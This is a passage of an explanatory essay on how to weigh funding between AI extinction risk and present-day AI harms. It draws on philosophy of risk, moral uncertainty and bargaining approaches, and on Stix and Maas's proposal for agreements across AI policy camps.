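Governments can't avoid imposing risk. Any system of criminal justice will sometimes imprison an innocent person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Police use of facial recognition could fail this test if one group bears most of the risk of wrongful arrest. So could training frontier AI models, if everyone bears the risk of extinction and a few investors get most of the profit.

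Special duties can become an excuse, because every organisation might decide that preventing extinction is somebody else's job. A company's duty to its victims explains why it should pay for B, but a foundation with no such duty can't use that as a reason to ignore A.

### When the moral theory is in doubt

A donor could know exactly what A and B would achieve and still be unsure which to fund. Perhaps she can't decide between Curran, who would help people in clear danger before reducing tiny risks to millions, and longtermists who count future lives. Philosophers call this doubt about which moral theory is right *moral uncertainty*.

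William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend one way of handling it in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018). They treat moral theories as expected value treats outcomes, multiplying each theory's verdict by the donor's credence in it, which is how likely she thinks it is to be true. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show what this implies for Jane, who is choosing between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens in her home town. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses this:

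- Deworming: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 per dollar
- Soup kitchens: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per dollar

Jane should therefore give everything to deworming, despite a 40% chance that the soup kitchens deserve it more.

This sum works only if both theories measure value in the same unit, and often they don't. Suppose one theory requires killing one person to save five, and another forbids all killing of the innocent. To weigh them, you would have to know whether killing an innocent person is worse according to the second theory than four extra deaths are according to the first. MacAskill and Ord limit their proposal to theories that allow such comparisons. Two theories that value happiness might use it as a common unit, but it is hard to see what unit Curran's contractualism shares with longtermism.

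If the donor assumes that a life counts equally on every theory, the theory that counts the most lives tends to determine the choice. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, A saves an expected ten billion lives. Even a donor who thinks there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that future people count would have to credit A with 1,000 expected lives, twice as many as B.

Another approach is to divide resources in proportion to credence in each moral view. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd discusses a donor who gives 60% of her donations to global health and 40% to future generations. Large philanthropists already do something similar. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. It is the biggest funder of AI safety and divides its money among several "worldviews".

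Some decisions can't be split. A donor can divide $1,000 between A and B, but a government can't both allow and forbid the same training run. Even when people can split their money, the shares may cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory on which she should create happy people and one on which she should create nobody. If she gives half her savings to fertility treatment and half to contraception, she achieves nothing according to either theory. A donor who funded one campaign to slow AI and another to speed it up could waste her money in the same way.

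Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest imagining a representative for each theory who owns a share of the money and can make deals. Jane's two representatives would agree to buy bednets, which are better than doing nothing under both theories. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt examined a related method in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They found that an improbable theory with huge stakes is somewhat less likely to dominate under this method than when theories are weighed by credence, but they tentatively preferred weighing by credence. Dividing the money seems reasonable for a donor choosing between A and B, since the projects don't undo each other and she doesn't have to assume that her theories measure value in the same unit. But it doesn't settle whether a government should allow a training run.

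### Agreeing on what to do

People with different theories can make deals too. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps in AI policy use an *incompletely theorized agreement*, an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Countries with very different beliefs adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. Stix and Maas think the approach suits urgent practical problems where the disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

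They give four areas where it might work:

- *Publishing research.* Some people worry that criminals will misuse it, and others that it will help someone build a dangerous advanced AI. Both can support more care over what researchers publish.
- *Military AI.* Campaigners from both camps have worked together for years on international rules.
- *Disinformation.* Voters need reliable information now, and a society will also need it to deal with more powerful AI later.
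- *Manipulation and surveillance.* Limits on both protect people's freedom today and make it harder for a future regime to fix its values in place forever.

Stix and Maas argue that a united group has more influence, because policymakers may treat quarrelling experts as rival interest groups. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. A public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 reduced that field to a caricature. These cases suggest that unity helps but don't prove it, since the scientists' success also depended on what the American and Soviet governments wanted.

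Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in the proposal. Such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying, and a change in AI may suddenly divide the people who made it. It is also a stopgap, and ending the argument early may prevent both camps from finding a policy they would like better. Finally, it may be too vague to change anything. Nearly everyone would sign a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but it wouldn't commit developers to anything, unlike a law that requires specific safety tests before a product goes on sale.

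Even if the camps agree on something specific, such as requiring independent audits, they still have to decide how auditors should divide their time. To do that, they would have to compare what one more hour of auditing would achieve on each danger, as with A and B.

### Mistakes on both sides

Three mistakes can make either danger look like the obvious priority.

- *Comparing a total with a margin.* "Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, and your project would save only 500" sets a whole problem against one project's effect. So does "Biased software affects millions of people, and your grant would cut the risk by one in a million." The fair comparison is between what each project would change for the same money.
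- *Comparing a worst case with an average case.* Someone who worries about extinction may compare it with an ordinary unfair rejection by hiring software. Someone who worries about present harms may compare the death of a child with an ordinary safety paper that few people read. Societal harms have a worst case too, such as a tyranny that never ends, and most safety projects will never save anyone.
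- *Comparing a probability with a severity.* "It's already happening" doesn't answer "everyone could die", and "everyone could die" doesn't answer "it's very unlikely". B's 500 deaths are certain and A's 8.3 billion are improbable, but neither fact ranks the projects until someone multiplies each number of deaths by how much the project would change their probability.
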